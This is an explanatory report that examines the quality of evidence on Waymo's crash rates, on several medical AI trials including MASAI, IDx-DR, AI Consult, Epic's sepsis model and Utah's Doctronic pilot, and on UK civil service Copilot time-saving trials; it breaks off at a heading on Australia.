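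The overall figure could also be misleading, because Waymo and human drivers split their miles differently between the cities. If human drivers had split theirs as Waymo did, their rate would have been about 3.84, and Waymo's would still have been 67% lower.

Teoh and colleagues found an 81% reduction in injury crashes, close to Waymo's own figure. They counted 14 Waymo injury crashes, plus seven with injuries of unknown severity, while Waymo counted 48 over a slightly longer period. The counts differ partly because Teoh and colleagues generally left out crashes in which someone complained of pain but went on their way. Waymo was stricter with itself in this respect, but it also raised the human benchmark to allow for unreported injuries.

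### How wrong would Waymo's data have to be?

The institute did its own analysis, but Waymo supplied the mileage and wrote the crash reports. Human drivers would have had about 203 police-reportable crashes over 50 million miles. For Waymo's cars to be no safer, about 139 of their crashes would have to be missing from the federal data or wrongly judged too minor to count. Alternatively, Waymo would have to have overstated its mileage about threefold, with its cars driving only about 16 million miles.

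An error of that size in the mileage is hard to believe. Waymo also reports mileage to California's Public Utilities Commission, and a false figure there could put its permits at risk. Hiding 139 crashes would be difficult too, since most crashes involve another driver, who may call the police, an insurer or a journalist. Even Cruise reported its 2023 crash, though it left out that the car had dragged a pedestrian.

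The researchers could more plausibly have misjudged some crashes. The sample contained 372 crashes involving driverless Waymos, and they judged 308 of them too minor to report. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions about those judgments, with the same mileage and human rate throughout.

| Which crashes count as police-reportable | Waymo crashes | Compared with human drivers |
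|---|---|---|
| Only those judged a clear "yes" | 25 | 88% lower |
| "Yes" and "maybe", as in the study | 64 | 68% lower |
| 24% more, as in a later outside coding | about 79 | 61% lower |
| The study's 64, plus rejected crashes with police involvement | about 113 | 44% lower |
| Every crash in the sample | 372 | 83% higher |

The third row uses *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), which recoded the federal reports. Jang had a language model apply written rules to each narrative, and the model classed 26.8% of crashes as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with the institute's 21.6%. The calculation assumes that the difference was the same for Waymo as for the other companies.

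The fourth row is a stricter test. The federal data mentioned some police involvement in 16% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues rejected. If that share holds for Waymo, about 49 of its rejected crashes involved the police. Counting all 49 is probably too strict, because an officer may attend a crash without filing a report.

Waymo looks much worse than human drivers in the last row because the comparison repeats Cummings's mistake. Waymo would be level with human drivers only if the researchers had wrongly rejected 45% of the 308 minor crashes.

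Several smaller errors could add up. If Waymo had overstated its miles by about 10% and the true number of reportable crashes were 50% higher than the number reported, its crash rate would still be 47% lower than human drivers' rate.

A company could play down a minor collision that only dents a door, but crashes that set off an airbag leave less room for judgment. Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers* reports that by the end of 2024 Waymo's cars had been in 13 such crashes in Phoenix and San Francisco, where human drivers would have had 78. In the figures to June 2026, the gap is 357 crashes, and a company could hardly conceal that many.

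### Who writes the crash narratives

Waymo has more influence over how serious its crashes seem than over how many there are. Teoh and colleagues relied on the companies' own crash narratives. Nearly all were partly or completely redacted, and phrases such as "sustained minor damage" could mean many things.

Jang measured how much these narratives leave out by comparing them with the tick-box answers in the same federal reports. The language model rejected 20 of the 112 crashes in which an airbag had inflated, and none of those 20 narratives mentioned the airbag. It also rejected 47% of crashes in which the report named a police agency, almost always because the narrative didn't mention the police. The institute avoided the airbag problem by counting every crash for which the data recorded an inflated airbag, regardless of the narrative.

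The companies' wording also affected which vehicle seemed to have hit the other. According to the recorded points of contact, the automated vehicle hit the other in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang had instructed the model to use only the geometry of the contact, but found that its answers still tended to follow the operator's framing. Human readers may be less easily swayed by wording, but the institute's researchers had to use the same narratives when they judged that Waymo was the main contributor to at most 10 of its 64 crashes.

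All of this could happen without dishonesty. An engineer writing a short account of a crash may focus on what the software did and leave out the police because another part of the form covers them.

### Deaths, empty cars and missing miles

The institute's data cover too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The institute found no fatal crashes in 50 million miles, but human drivers would have had only about 1.1, so a fleet that was no safer would have had about a one in three chance of the same result. Waymo doesn't publish a separate figure for deaths. It says it has driven too little for a statistically significant one and plans to add it later. But at the institute's rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes in the 271.3 million miles Waymo has driven, so a total of none or one would already be informative.

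Some types of crash are also too rare to judge. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% above the human rate, but this was based on three crashes, so the true rate could be anywhere from 62% below the human rate to almost four times as high. Waymo's newer figures are more reassuring, with nine cyclist injury crashes against an expected 65.

The robotaxi was empty in 31 of the institute's 64 crashes. Empty cars have no passengers to be hurt, which lowers the injury rate without making the driving any better. Six of the crashes with empty cars involved a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 with people inside. If the empty cars had been occupied and had the same injury rate as the others, there would have been about 29 such crashes instead of 21. Waymo's rate would then have been 66% below the rate for human drivers, instead of 75%.

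Jang found a similar effect across all driverless companies. Crashes of human-driven cars injured someone more often than robotaxi crashes did, and empty robotaxis accounted for about 42% of that difference. Waymo points out that its airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes that set off an airbag have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. That is a good reason to think empty cars explain only part of the benefit. The benefit to a passenger is still likely to be somewhat smaller than the headline injury figure suggests.

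Neither the institute's analysis nor Waymo's latest comparison covers freeways. The institute's data end in 2024, and Waymo has since driven more than four times as many miles as the institute examined. The software, the cities and the traffic have changed since then. Federal investigators have also opened an inquiry into a later crash in which a Waymo hit a nine-year-old in a school zone. Waymo itself produced most of the public comparison with human drivers for this later period.

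### How independent is the institute?

The insurers who fund the institute have an interest in crash rates, but they don't need Waymo to win permits or sell rides. If anything, they need to know the true risk to price it.

The institute's researchers do have professional ties to Waymo. Teoh and Kidd helped write the RAVE checklist (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation), a guide to comparing automated vehicles with human drivers. Its 15 authors also included Kusano, Scanlon and Victor from Waymo, and Di Lillo, who led the Swiss Re study. The checklist recommends using matching crash definitions and driving conditions for both groups, and reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Waymo says its research follows the checklist, which is being developed into an international standard. Waymo's web page also quotes the institute's chief research officer, David Zuby, under the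 heading "Waymo Safety Research Partners".

This kind of cooperation has advantages, because the rules are public and a company that helped write them can't easily complain when a result goes against it. But the two groups may share assumptions that neither questions, such as treating the average human driver as a suitable benchmark. Teoh and colleagues acknowledge that a rate below the human average doesn't make a fleet "safe", and that it is equally legitimate to ask how the fleet compares with how well a person could drive.

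The institute still judged each crash itself. It used a different method from Waymo's, did not adjust upward for crashes that people fail to report, and published weak results for San Francisco and Austin. Its study is therefore much better evidence than another paper by Waymo's staff would be, though it is not a full audit.

### Why the result covers only Waymo

Waymo's record is weak evidence about the safety of other driverless cars, which use different software and sensors and may follow different rules for when to stop. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024), an early comparison in San Francisco, put Waymo's driverless cars at 14.1 crashes per million miles and human Uber drivers at 15.5. Cruise's rate was about 59 in its driverless pilot and 64 in its later commercial service.

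These figures are rough, because Waymo had driven only about a million miles in that period and it is unclear how minor a crash the Uber figures included. But they suggest that Waymo crashed about as often as human ride-hailing drivers when crashes of all severities are counted. They also suggest that Cruise crashed more than four times as often as Waymo, so a prediction of Cruise's crash rate based on Waymo's would have been far too low.

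The institute didn't have enough mileage data from Cruise or Zoox, so it could only compare the kinds of crashes each company had. About 35% of Cruise's crashes were serious enough to report to the police, compared with 18% of Waymo's, but a company could have a high share of serious crashes because it had few minor ones.

Teoh and colleagues want companies to report their miles by month and location, and to separate driverless miles from supervised ones. They also want a ban on completely redacted crash narratives, standard descriptions of damage and injuries, and a record of whether the software, a person in the car or a remote operator was driving just before impact. They say that without these changes, researchers won't be able to keep up as fleets grow, because reading every narrative takes too long.

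Wider access to insurance claims would help too, because outsiders could check crash rates without relying on the operator's account. Teoh and colleagues say limited availability is one weakness of claims data. The main published comparisons for driverless taxis come from Swiss Re and Waymo, and independent researchers would need the underlying claims and mileage to repeat them.

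## How much control did developers have over medical AI trials?

Anyone checking Waymo's safety has to start from mileage and crash reports that Waymo supplied. Medical trials can give the developer less control over the result, because hospitals and clinics hold the patients' records and outside doctors can judge the outcomes. Developers had much less control in some trials than in others. The table runs from a Swedish trial that academics led to a Utah pilot in which nearly all the evidence comes from the developer.

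| Case | Who paid | Who held the data | Who judged the outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI breast screening trial | Public and charitable funds | Swedish researchers and the public health service | Screening radiologists, with biopsies to confirm cancers |
| IDx-DR eye test | IDx, the developer | Two contractors, which kept the results from IDx until the end | An outside reading centre |
| AI Consult, 2025 study | OpenAI | Penda Health, which shared a copy without patient identifiers | Physicians whom OpenAI selected |
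| Epic's own sepsis figures | Epic | Epic and hospitals that worked with it | Nobody directly; Epic used billing codes |
| Utah prescription renewals | Doctronic, which charges patients a fee | Doctronic, which reports to the state each month | Supervising clinicians, with Doctronic analysing the disagreements |

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each woman's X-rays. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned women to either this double reading or a reading supported by Transpara, software from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical. Transpara scored each examination for risk and gave the radiologists advice as they read. One radiologist read examinations with low or intermediate scores and two read those with high scores, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

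Researchers at Lund University led the trial of more than 100,000 women. The Swedish Cancer Society, regional cancer centres and public research funds funded it, and none of them sells the software.

According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the researchers had planned three analyses in advance. An interim safety analysis covered the first 80,033 women. Radiologists with AI support found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 with standard reading. The difference just missed statistical significance, and the researchers claimed only that detection had not fallen. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups.

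Later results were stronger. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, a difference of about one extra cancer for every 700 women. Radiologists also had 44% less reading to do. Much of that reduction came from the study design, which assigned one radiologist instead of two to most women. Nobody knew beforehand whether a single radiologist would miss cancers.

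Finding more cancers doesn't prove that women benefit, because some tumours would never have caused harm. A more demanding test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. If AI support helps radiologists catch dangerous tumours early, fewer should turn up later. The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, a difference that chance could explain. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported reading was not appreciably worse on this measure, and it did, but it did not establish that AI-supported reading was better.

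Sensitivity, the share of all cancers that screening caught, rose by 6.7 percentage points. Every extra tumour found at screening raises sensitivity, even a harmless one, so the rise is not separate evidence of a benefit. Most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is more reassuring because screening is supposed to find cancers like these.

The academics had some ties to the developer. Kristina Lång, who leads MASAI, had a ScreenPoint employee as a co-author on *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021), which studied earlier scans from 429 women with interval cancers. She therefore had some scientific stake in the idea. The radiologists also knew when they had the software's help, and an enthusiast might have looked harder. But neither Lång's stake nor a radiologist's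 enthusiasm could change a biopsy result, and interval cancers usually come to light when a woman notices a symptom, regardless of anyone's hopes for the trial.

The expert panel also cites two non-randomised studies in which AI support raised detection by 17% and 18%. Their results make it less likely that the extra cancers detected in MASAI were a local fluke, but they can't settle how AI support affects interval cancers.

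### An eye test whose developer paid for the trial

IDx, a company in Iowa, made IDx-DR to detect diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. The software gives a result without a doctor looking at the images. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested it on 900 people with diabetes at ten American primary care sites. The apparent conflict of interest was very strong, because IDx paid for the trial and Abràmoff, who founded the company, helped to design it.

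IDx gave up most of its control over the result. Before the trial began, a contractor locked the software so that nobody could adjust it. The same contractor maintained the system and held the images and results in escrow, so IDx could not see them until the data were final. A second contractor managed the data and monitored the sites. Clinic staff took the photographs after four hours of training and had to confirm that they had never photographed eyes before.

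Certified photographers took a second, more detailed set of images to determine who had the disease. Three readers at the Wisconsin Fundus Photograph Reading Center, a university centre that grades eye images for drug trials, judged each set without knowing IDx-DR's result.

IDx-DR detected 87.2% of people with more than mild diabetic eye disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. The researchers had discussed the targets of 85% and 82.5% with the FDA beforehand. The system identified 37 of the 38 people whose retinal photographs showed sight-threatening disease. The FDA authorised it in 2018 as the first diagnostic AI that could work without a clinician to interpret the images.

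It is slightly generous to say that sensitivity "exceeded the target". The main analysis included only 198 diseased patients, so the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 81.8%. The trial comfortably passed its formal statistical test, which was whether sensitivity exceeded 75%.

Missing results could also have affected the measured sensitivity. The reading centre had no complete grading for 40 people. Abràmoff and colleagues recalculated as if the software had been wrong about all of them, and sensitivity fell to 80.7%, below the 85% target but above the 75% floor. The software could not get a good enough image for another 33 people, ten of whom had the disease. Counting these ten as misses would give a sensitivity of about 83%.

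### Which of the safeguards did the work?

The reading centre made the most visible difference. In an earlier laboratory test, an almost identical version of IDx-DR had a sensitivity of 97%. A clinic relying on that figure would have expected to miss three of every 100 patients with the disease, but the trial results suggest it would miss about 13.

Abràmoff and colleagues give three likely reasons for the drop, two of which concern the images experts used to decide the correct diagnosis. In the laboratory, experts had judged the same images as the software, but in the trial they had better images that covered more than twice as much of the retina, so they could see disease that the software could not detect. The third reason is that the trial enrolled patients as they came, whereas laboratory collections are often selected in ways that make the software look more accurate.

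The better cameras lowered the figure, and an in-house team using them might have found much the same. Independence matters more for borderline eyes, where someone has to judge whether the disease is mild or worse, and those judgments can change the result a lot. *Diabetic Retinopathy Detection*, a review of AI eye tests, cites a later Dutch study of IDx-DR in which sensitivity ranged from 79% to 91% depending on the grading standard.

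The lock and the escrow probably affected the trial's credibility more than its results. Without the lock, a developer could have adjusted the software's threshold during the trial, trading false alarms for detections until both the detection and false-alarm rates passed. The escrow mattered when too few patients with the disease were enrolling. A statistician who had not seen the software's results decided to start recruiting people with poorly controlled blood sugar, as the protocol allowed. If IDx had been watching the results, the same change would have looked like an attempt to rescue a failing trial.

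The targets stopped the company from declaring success at whatever level the software reached. But someone has to choose the targets, and 75% was a low minimum for software that had scored 97% in the laboratory. The trial also measured only whether the software recognised disease, and did not follow patients to see whether fewer lost their sight.

### OpenAI's clinical assistant in Nairobi

OpenAI had more influence over the first study of AI Consult than IDx had over its own trial, because OpenAI employees helped analyse the data. The random assignment was sound, with 57 clinicians using the tool and 49 working without it. The software still ran silently for the second group, so researchers could see what it would have flagged.

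Korom and colleagues had 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, grade the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits. A score of one or two out of five counted as an error. The graders did not know which clinicians had AI Consult or what the study was about, so they could not knowingly favour OpenAI's product. They often disagreed. When two of them graded the same visit, their agreement on whether there was an error scored between 0.22 and 0.29, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Random disagreement like this should make the difference between the groups look smaller than it was.

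The larger problem is that the graders judged care from clinicians' notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more, and by the end of the study the typical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The biggest improvement was in history-taking, where errors fell by 32%. A clinician who asked the right questions but wrote down few of the answers would have received a poor grade, so part of the improvement may be better record-keeping.

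OpenAI's own models graded in the same way as the physicians, and their ratings showed a larger benefit. Treatment errors fell by 22% in GPT-4.1's ratings, compared with 13% in the physicians'. Korom and colleagues suggest this may be because clinicians had spent weeks adjusting their notes to satisfy a language model.

Only about 39% of patients responded to Penda's telephone calls, too few to show whether patients got better. Their answers were also a doubtful guide to the quality of care. Patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek help elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they got the pills they wanted.

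Penda's staff filed 12 safety reports during the study, two of them about deaths, one in each group. AI Consult had raised urgent alerts in both cases. The clinician in the comparison group could not see the alerts, and it is unclear whether the clinician in the other group saw them.

### What later researchers found at Penda

Penda had audited 100 cases from an earlier version of AI Consult and found no harmful advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) had a panel of physicians review 1,469 visits with that version. The panel judged the advice potentially harmful in 115 visits (7.8%), and clinicians adopted at least part of that advice in 67 of them. The panel also found 118 visits in which the tool had reduced a risk in the clinician's original notes. Follow-up found no patients injured by the potentially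 harmful advice.

Chance doesn't easily explain the gap between the two reviews. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, an audit of about 100 cases would find none only about once in 3,000 times. But most of the 115 harmful cases raised only minor concerns. Major concerns arose in 2.5% of visits, and Penda's audit would have had about an 8% chance of finding none of those. The most likely explanation is that Penda's own quality team used a stricter definition of harmful advice, although the two reviews also covered different months. The later review published the unfavorable figure even though three of its authors worked for Penda.

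The later randomised trial used the newer version and measured patient outcomes better. Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 people at Penda's 16 clinics. The callers who followed up with patients did not know who had been treated with AI support, and lost touch with fewer than 1%. Six Kenyan family physicians, who also did not know which group patients were in, decided which cases counted as treatment failure. An outside safety board could recommend stopping the trial.

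Treatment failure did not fall significantly. The plausible range for the effect ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that comments on notes.

The panel confirmed the main finding of OpenAI's study. In 2,000 visits that the physicians reviewed, the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher with AI Consult. OpenAI's choice of graders therefore probably doesn't explain the lower error rate in its own study. The later trial supports the claim that clinicians wrote better notes and plans with AI Consult, but it doesn't prove that patients recovered more often.

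Several things could explain the gap. The panel reviewed 1,000 urgent alerts and judged more than 90% safe and appropriate, but clinicians followed only 195 in full. This time Penda gave them no extra encouragement to use the tool. The trial also began in the same clinics four days after the first study ended, so some clinicians in the comparison group may already have learned from AI Consult, which would have narrowed the difference.

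The Gates Foundation funded the trial separately from OpenAI, though that separation later weakened. PATH (2025) announced the trial in March 2025, four months before OpenAI's results appeared, so nobody commissioned it to defend or refute those results. In January 2026, the foundation announced a $50 million joint investment with OpenAI to bring AI tools to primary care clinics, according to The Borgen Project. All the patients had enrolled by then, but the trial's paper did not appear until June.

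### Epic's sepsis alert

Epic Systems sells electronic records software to American hospitals. The software came with a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model before researchers at the University of Michigan published a large outside test of it in 2021.

Epic's fact sheet gave its sepsis model a score of 76% to 83%. The score measures how often a model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, so guessing would get 50%. The Michigan researchers tested the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays from 2018 and 2019 and got 63%, Becker's Hospital Review reported. At the alert setting they used, it caught 33% of sepsis cases and raised no alert for 83% of patients without sepsis, according to Patient Safety Solutions.

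At those percentages, the model would raise enough false alarms to tire doctors. If 70 of every 1,000 patients had sepsis, it would flag about 23 of them, along with about 158 patients who did not have it, so only one alert in eight would be right. Doctors would already be treating many of the patients it correctly flagged. The study's first author told MedCity News (2021) that the model offered "only minimal benefit above usual clinical practice".

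Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic disputed the Michigan team's findings. One of the Michigan researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but he explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which he considered too imprecise to be useful to doctors. The Michigan team also left out scores that came after a clinician had stepped in. A model can seem better at predicting sepsis than it is if it gets credit for patients who are already on antibiotics.

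Epic had therefore chosen an easier definition of success, and its customers couldn't easily tell how much that mattered. They may also have had a financial reason not to check. The health news site STAT reported in 2021 that Epic had paid some hospital systems as much as $1 million under a programme that rewarded them for using its products, including its predictive models. A hospital that had taken such a payment would have found it awkward to announce that the model didn't work.

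The Michigan figures apply to an older version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic revised the model, changed its definition of sepsis and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients before using it. The revised model's accuracy can therefore differ between hospitals, and a good result at one is weak evidence about another. A hospital that buys it today has to run its own version of the Michigan test.

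### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah has allowed Doctronic, a health technology company, to test AI on patients with much less evidence than IDx needed. In January 2026 the state announced a 12-month pilot in which the company's software renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The pilot covers 192 drugs, according to *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), and excludes controlled substances. Each renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*.

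Doctronic's main published evidence was its own claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time, as Deseret News (2026) reported. A figure like that means almost nothing for renewals, where the useful measure is how often the software identifies patients who should be refused. If doctors approve 99 of every 100 routine requests, a program that approved everything would match their decisions 99% of the time and identify none of those patients.

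The pilot could produce that number because physicians at first check the software's decisions before any prescription reaches a pharmacy. Published accounts disagree about how long this lasts. Healthesystems, a company that manages pharmacy benefits, describes a check on the first 250 patients, then a review after the fact for the next 1,000. Dinsmore, a law firm, describes a check on the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, then random samples of about 10%. If the check covers only 250 patients across all 192 drugs, physicians would see many of the drugs only once or not at all.

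Each month Doctronic must tell the state how many renewals patients requested, how many the software accepted or refused, and what the supervising physician decided. According to an update in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, about three months after the launch the office had received two reports, and physicians were still approving every prescription. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

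The lack of serious incidents among 250 patients is weak evidence, because a physician stood between the software and every patient. Even without a physician, that result would be compatible with a true rate of serious incidents of about 1.2%. The disagreements between the software and clinicians are more informative. Doctronic analysed these itself and rated none of them above "minor-to-moderate risk". It used a published scale, which helps, but it was still assessing its own software's mistakes. An outside team that tried to trick the system found vulnerabilities, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

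The office said it had no robust evidence of benefit because most measures of benefit were due in later phases. The office and Doctronic had also agreed to change what data the company would collect, with safety first and economic and health effects later. That order is sensible, but the agreement gave the developer a say in the measurements after the pilot had begun.

The state also has a stake in the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) called Utah the first state to "safely evaluate" such a system, before there were any results to evaluate. The office that oversees the pilot is part of that department. The office has since said that it does not endorse the product, and it has examined some hard questions, including, in a May memorandum, whether Doctronic should need access to patients'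 existing health records.

*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July the board wanted the pilot stopped. Utah had waived the laws that would normally forbid the pilot, and the FDA had signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The pilot was apparently still running on 12 October, when *Utah Sandbox Approves AI Prescription Refills* (Yesil, 2026) described regulators as letting algorithms handle routine renewals. The pilot's 12 months are nearly up, so the state will soon have to decide whether to continue it, probably with much better evidence on safety than on benefit.

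### Could anyone else have run these trials?

Developers can argue, with some truth, that they have to run trials like these because nobody else has the access or the money. A new product may exist only on the developer's computers, and a tool often needs engineers on hand when it is used with real patients, as Penda's slow software did. Outside testing may also get harder. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, an editorial published with the Michigan study warned that hospitals might not be able to test more complex models, which would leave more of the responsibility with developers.

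MASAI is a strong counterexample on both access and money. Academics with public and charitable funding ran a larger trial than any of the developers did. But they had unusual advantages, because Sweden was already screening these women and recording their cancers, and the software was a finished product that a health service could use. The trial was also slow. Women began to enrol in 2021 and the interval cancer results came out in 2026, by which time a developer would normally have replaced the software several times. A company that releases a new model every few months can fairly say that it can't wait that long.

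IDx paid for its own trial, and probably nobody else would have, but it didn't need to see the results early, manage the data or grade the eyes. Even with these safeguards, the trial enrolled all its patients in seven months. IDx had a strong incentive to accept the safeguards because it needed the FDA's authorisation. OpenAI and Penda faced no such demand, and Kenya's device regulator later decided that AI Consult was outside its remit.

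The argument also fails for Epic. Michigan was a customer, so it had both the software and the patient records. Any large hospital with a few data scientists could have done the same study years earlier.

The developers' case is strongest where serious outcomes are rare, because trials then need many patients. The organisations behind the second Kenyan trial decided not to extend it to the 100,000 or more patients it would have needed, partly because of the cost. OpenAI could afford a trial of that size, and could pay for it on the terms that IDx accepted, with the model locked and another organisation holding the results until the end.

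## What have government trials of chatbots and AI assistants measured?

In the second AI Consult trial, physicians judged which treatments had failed without knowing who had used the software. Government trials of AI have seldom included this kind of blind assessment. Evaluators of assistants for civil servants have mostly asked users how much time they thought they saved. If anyone has graded the answers of chatbots for the public, it has usually been the agency that built the chatbot.

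### Twenty-six minutes a day

In the three-month British trial, 20,000 public employees received Microsoft 365 Copilot, which works inside programs such as Word and Teams to draft text, summarise meetings and search files.

The average saving of 26 minutes a day came from users' own estimates in a survey near the end of the trial. The Government Digital Service cautiously counted any saving of more than an hour as 60 minutes. About 17% of users noticed no clear saving, while more than a third reported saving over half an hour. These estimates are hard to make because someone who writes an email with Copilot has to imagine how long the same email would have taken without it, and few people have ever timed themselves.

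The trial had no formal comparison group, as the Department for Work and Pensions, which took part, pointed out in *An Evaluation of DWP's Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026). Nobody measured how long similar staff without Copilot took to do similar work.

Keen users were probably over-represented too. The Government Digital Service spread the licences across departments roughly in proportion to their staff, but that didn't determine who got one within each department. Two departments have described how they chose recipients. The Department for Work and Pensions gave licences to staff who volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, first come, first served. The Department for Business and Trade gave about 70% to volunteers and the rest to staff it picked at random.

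The survey probably skewed the sample further towards people who used Copilot. In a typical month about a fifth of licence holders did not use it, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had never used it. The two measures aren't quite the same, though, because someone who tried Copilot in October and then gave up would count towards the first figure in later months but not the second.

The Government Digital Service admitted that it could not tell how people spent the time they saved, and advised readers to consult other research on what such estimates are worth. It concluded that the limitations it listed, including the Christmas holidays and busy staff, had not changed its positive findings, but it did not list the lack of a comparison group.

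### From minutes to person-years

On 2 June 2025 Peter Kyle, then Technology Secretary, presented the results at a London festival alongside the former prime minister Tony Blair. "AI isn't just a future promise – it's a present reality," he said, in a statement that Microsoft also published.

The announcement's figure of 1,130 person-years, or full years of one employee's work, is based on 26 minutes a day for each of 20,000 licence holders. Over a working year of 230 days, 26 minutes a day adds up to about 100 hours, or 13 working days. For 20,000 people, that makes 260,000 days, which is 1,130 years when divided by 230. The table shows how the figure changes under other assumptions.

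| Who saved time, and how much | Person-years |
|---|---|
| All 20,000 licence holders saved 13 days | 1,130 |
| Only the 80% who used Copilot in a typical month saved 13 days | 904 |
| All 20,000 saved time, but half as much as they thought | 565 |
| Only the 7,115 who answered the survey saved 13 days | 402 |

The last row understates the saving, because many people who didn't answer the survey must have found Copilot useful. But the data don't rule out the second or third row. All four rows also assume that a saving reported in the trial's last weeks would continue all year, and that nobody lost time elsewhere, for example by correcting a colleague's careless Copilot draft.

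Converting the time saved into money takes more assumptions. If the whole civil service, about half a million people, saved 26 minutes a day and each person cost £60,000 a year, the time would be worth about £1.7 billion. That is less than 4% of the £45 billion target mentioned in the announcement, and it would not be a cash saving. In a team of 17, the saved minutes add up to one full-time job, but they are scattered across 17 people's days, so a manager can't easily use them to cut a post or take on a new project.

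One success story in the announcement is also hard to reconcile with the trial. Microsoft quoted a work coach "involved in the trial" who had used Copilot to help a self-employed jobseeker win seven new bookings. Work coaches see claimants in Jobcentres, but according to the Department for Work and Pensions, its trial covered head office staff, and frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres had no access to Copilot. The coach may have been on a head office posting, or have used the free version that all the department's staff received in April 2025. Either way, the story is weak evidence about the service most claimants got during the trial.

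### Did the saved time lead to more work?

The Department for Business and Trade had 1,000 of the licences and measured time more carefully in *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025). Licence holders kept a diary for a week in November, recording how long each task took with Copilot and how long they thought it would have taken without it. If they threw away Copilot's output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the department counted the time as lost.

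This cut the average saving on data analysis from two hours per task to 0.6 hours. Generating images went from saving an hour and a half to losing half an hour, because many of the images were ones nobody used or would otherwise have made. Drafting documents held up best, at 1.3 hours saved.

The adjusted savings, weighted by how often people recorded each task, come to roughly 25 minutes per working day for each person who returned a diary. This is very close to the cross-government figure but doesn't independently confirm it, because the department was part of the larger trial and both figures rely on users' guesses. Only 32% of licence holders took part in the diary study, and volunteers were about twice as likely to take part as people given a licence at random.

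The department also ran a small test in which a researcher timed six staff with Copilot and five without on set tasks, and an analyst marked the results blind. Copilot users summarised reports more accurately and in under 13 minutes, compared with nearly 42 for the others. They were slower at analysing a spreadsheet and made more mistakes. They finished presentation slides almost eight minutes sooner, but scored 1.5 out of 5 for accuracy, while people working without Copilot scored 5. A survey that asked only about time saved would have missed that difference in accuracy. With so few participants, differences in skill could explain any of these results.

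The department found no robust evidence that the time savings raised productivity, but this question was not a key aim of the trial and the department collected little data on it. Colleagues without licences noticed no improvement among those with them, but the department interviewed only six such colleagues. The trial therefore leaves the effect on productivity open. The headline of Civil Service World's *Copilot* (2025), that the trial had found "no productivity improvement", was stronger than the department's own wording.

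The department could have made part of the pilot a randomised trial without using more licences. It chose about 300 licence holders at random from its staff, and a second random sample, of staff without licences, would have given it a fair comparison group. Instead it compared the randomly chosen users with the volunteers, and found no detectable difference in how satisfied they were.

### A comparison group that started out different

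The Department for Work and Pensions compared survey answers from about 1,700 Copilot users and 2,500 non-users, and settled its analysis plan before collecting the data. It asked both groups how long they spent each day on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. It then used regression to compare the groups while allowing for differences in factors such as age, grade and job. It reported that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day.

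That result depends heavily on adjusting for people's interest in AI. Without any adjustments, the difference between users and non-users was 10 minutes, and allowing for grade, gender, age, job and health barely changed it. When the analysts also allowed for interest in AI, the difference rose to 19 minutes. The plausible ranges for the unadjusted and final estimates, 7 to 12 minutes and 17 to 22, do not overlap.

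The department's explanation is that people keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks anyway, which hides part of Copilot's benefit unless the analysis allows for it. This may be right, but it can't be checked because nobody measured how long either group spent on the tasks before the trial. The department also asked users about their initial interest only after they had used Copilot for months, and a good experience could have led them to remember being more interested than they were.

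The 19 minutes also appears to be an average per task rather than a daily total. The savings on the eight tasks range from 9 to 26 minutes and average 19. They add up to 155 minutes, but when the department asked users directly, only 30% said they saved more than an hour a day. So the figure can't sensibly be compared with the cross-government trial's 26 minutes or treated as a more rigorous version of it.

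The department openly acknowledged the larger problem that people who ask for an AI assistant differ from those who don't, and that no adjustment is certain to remove the difference. Unlike the cross-government trial, it also learned how users spent the time they saved. Of the users who saved time, 89% said they had spent it on other work tasks, and about 60% said they had used it to improve their work or to plan.

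### Australia and the coders

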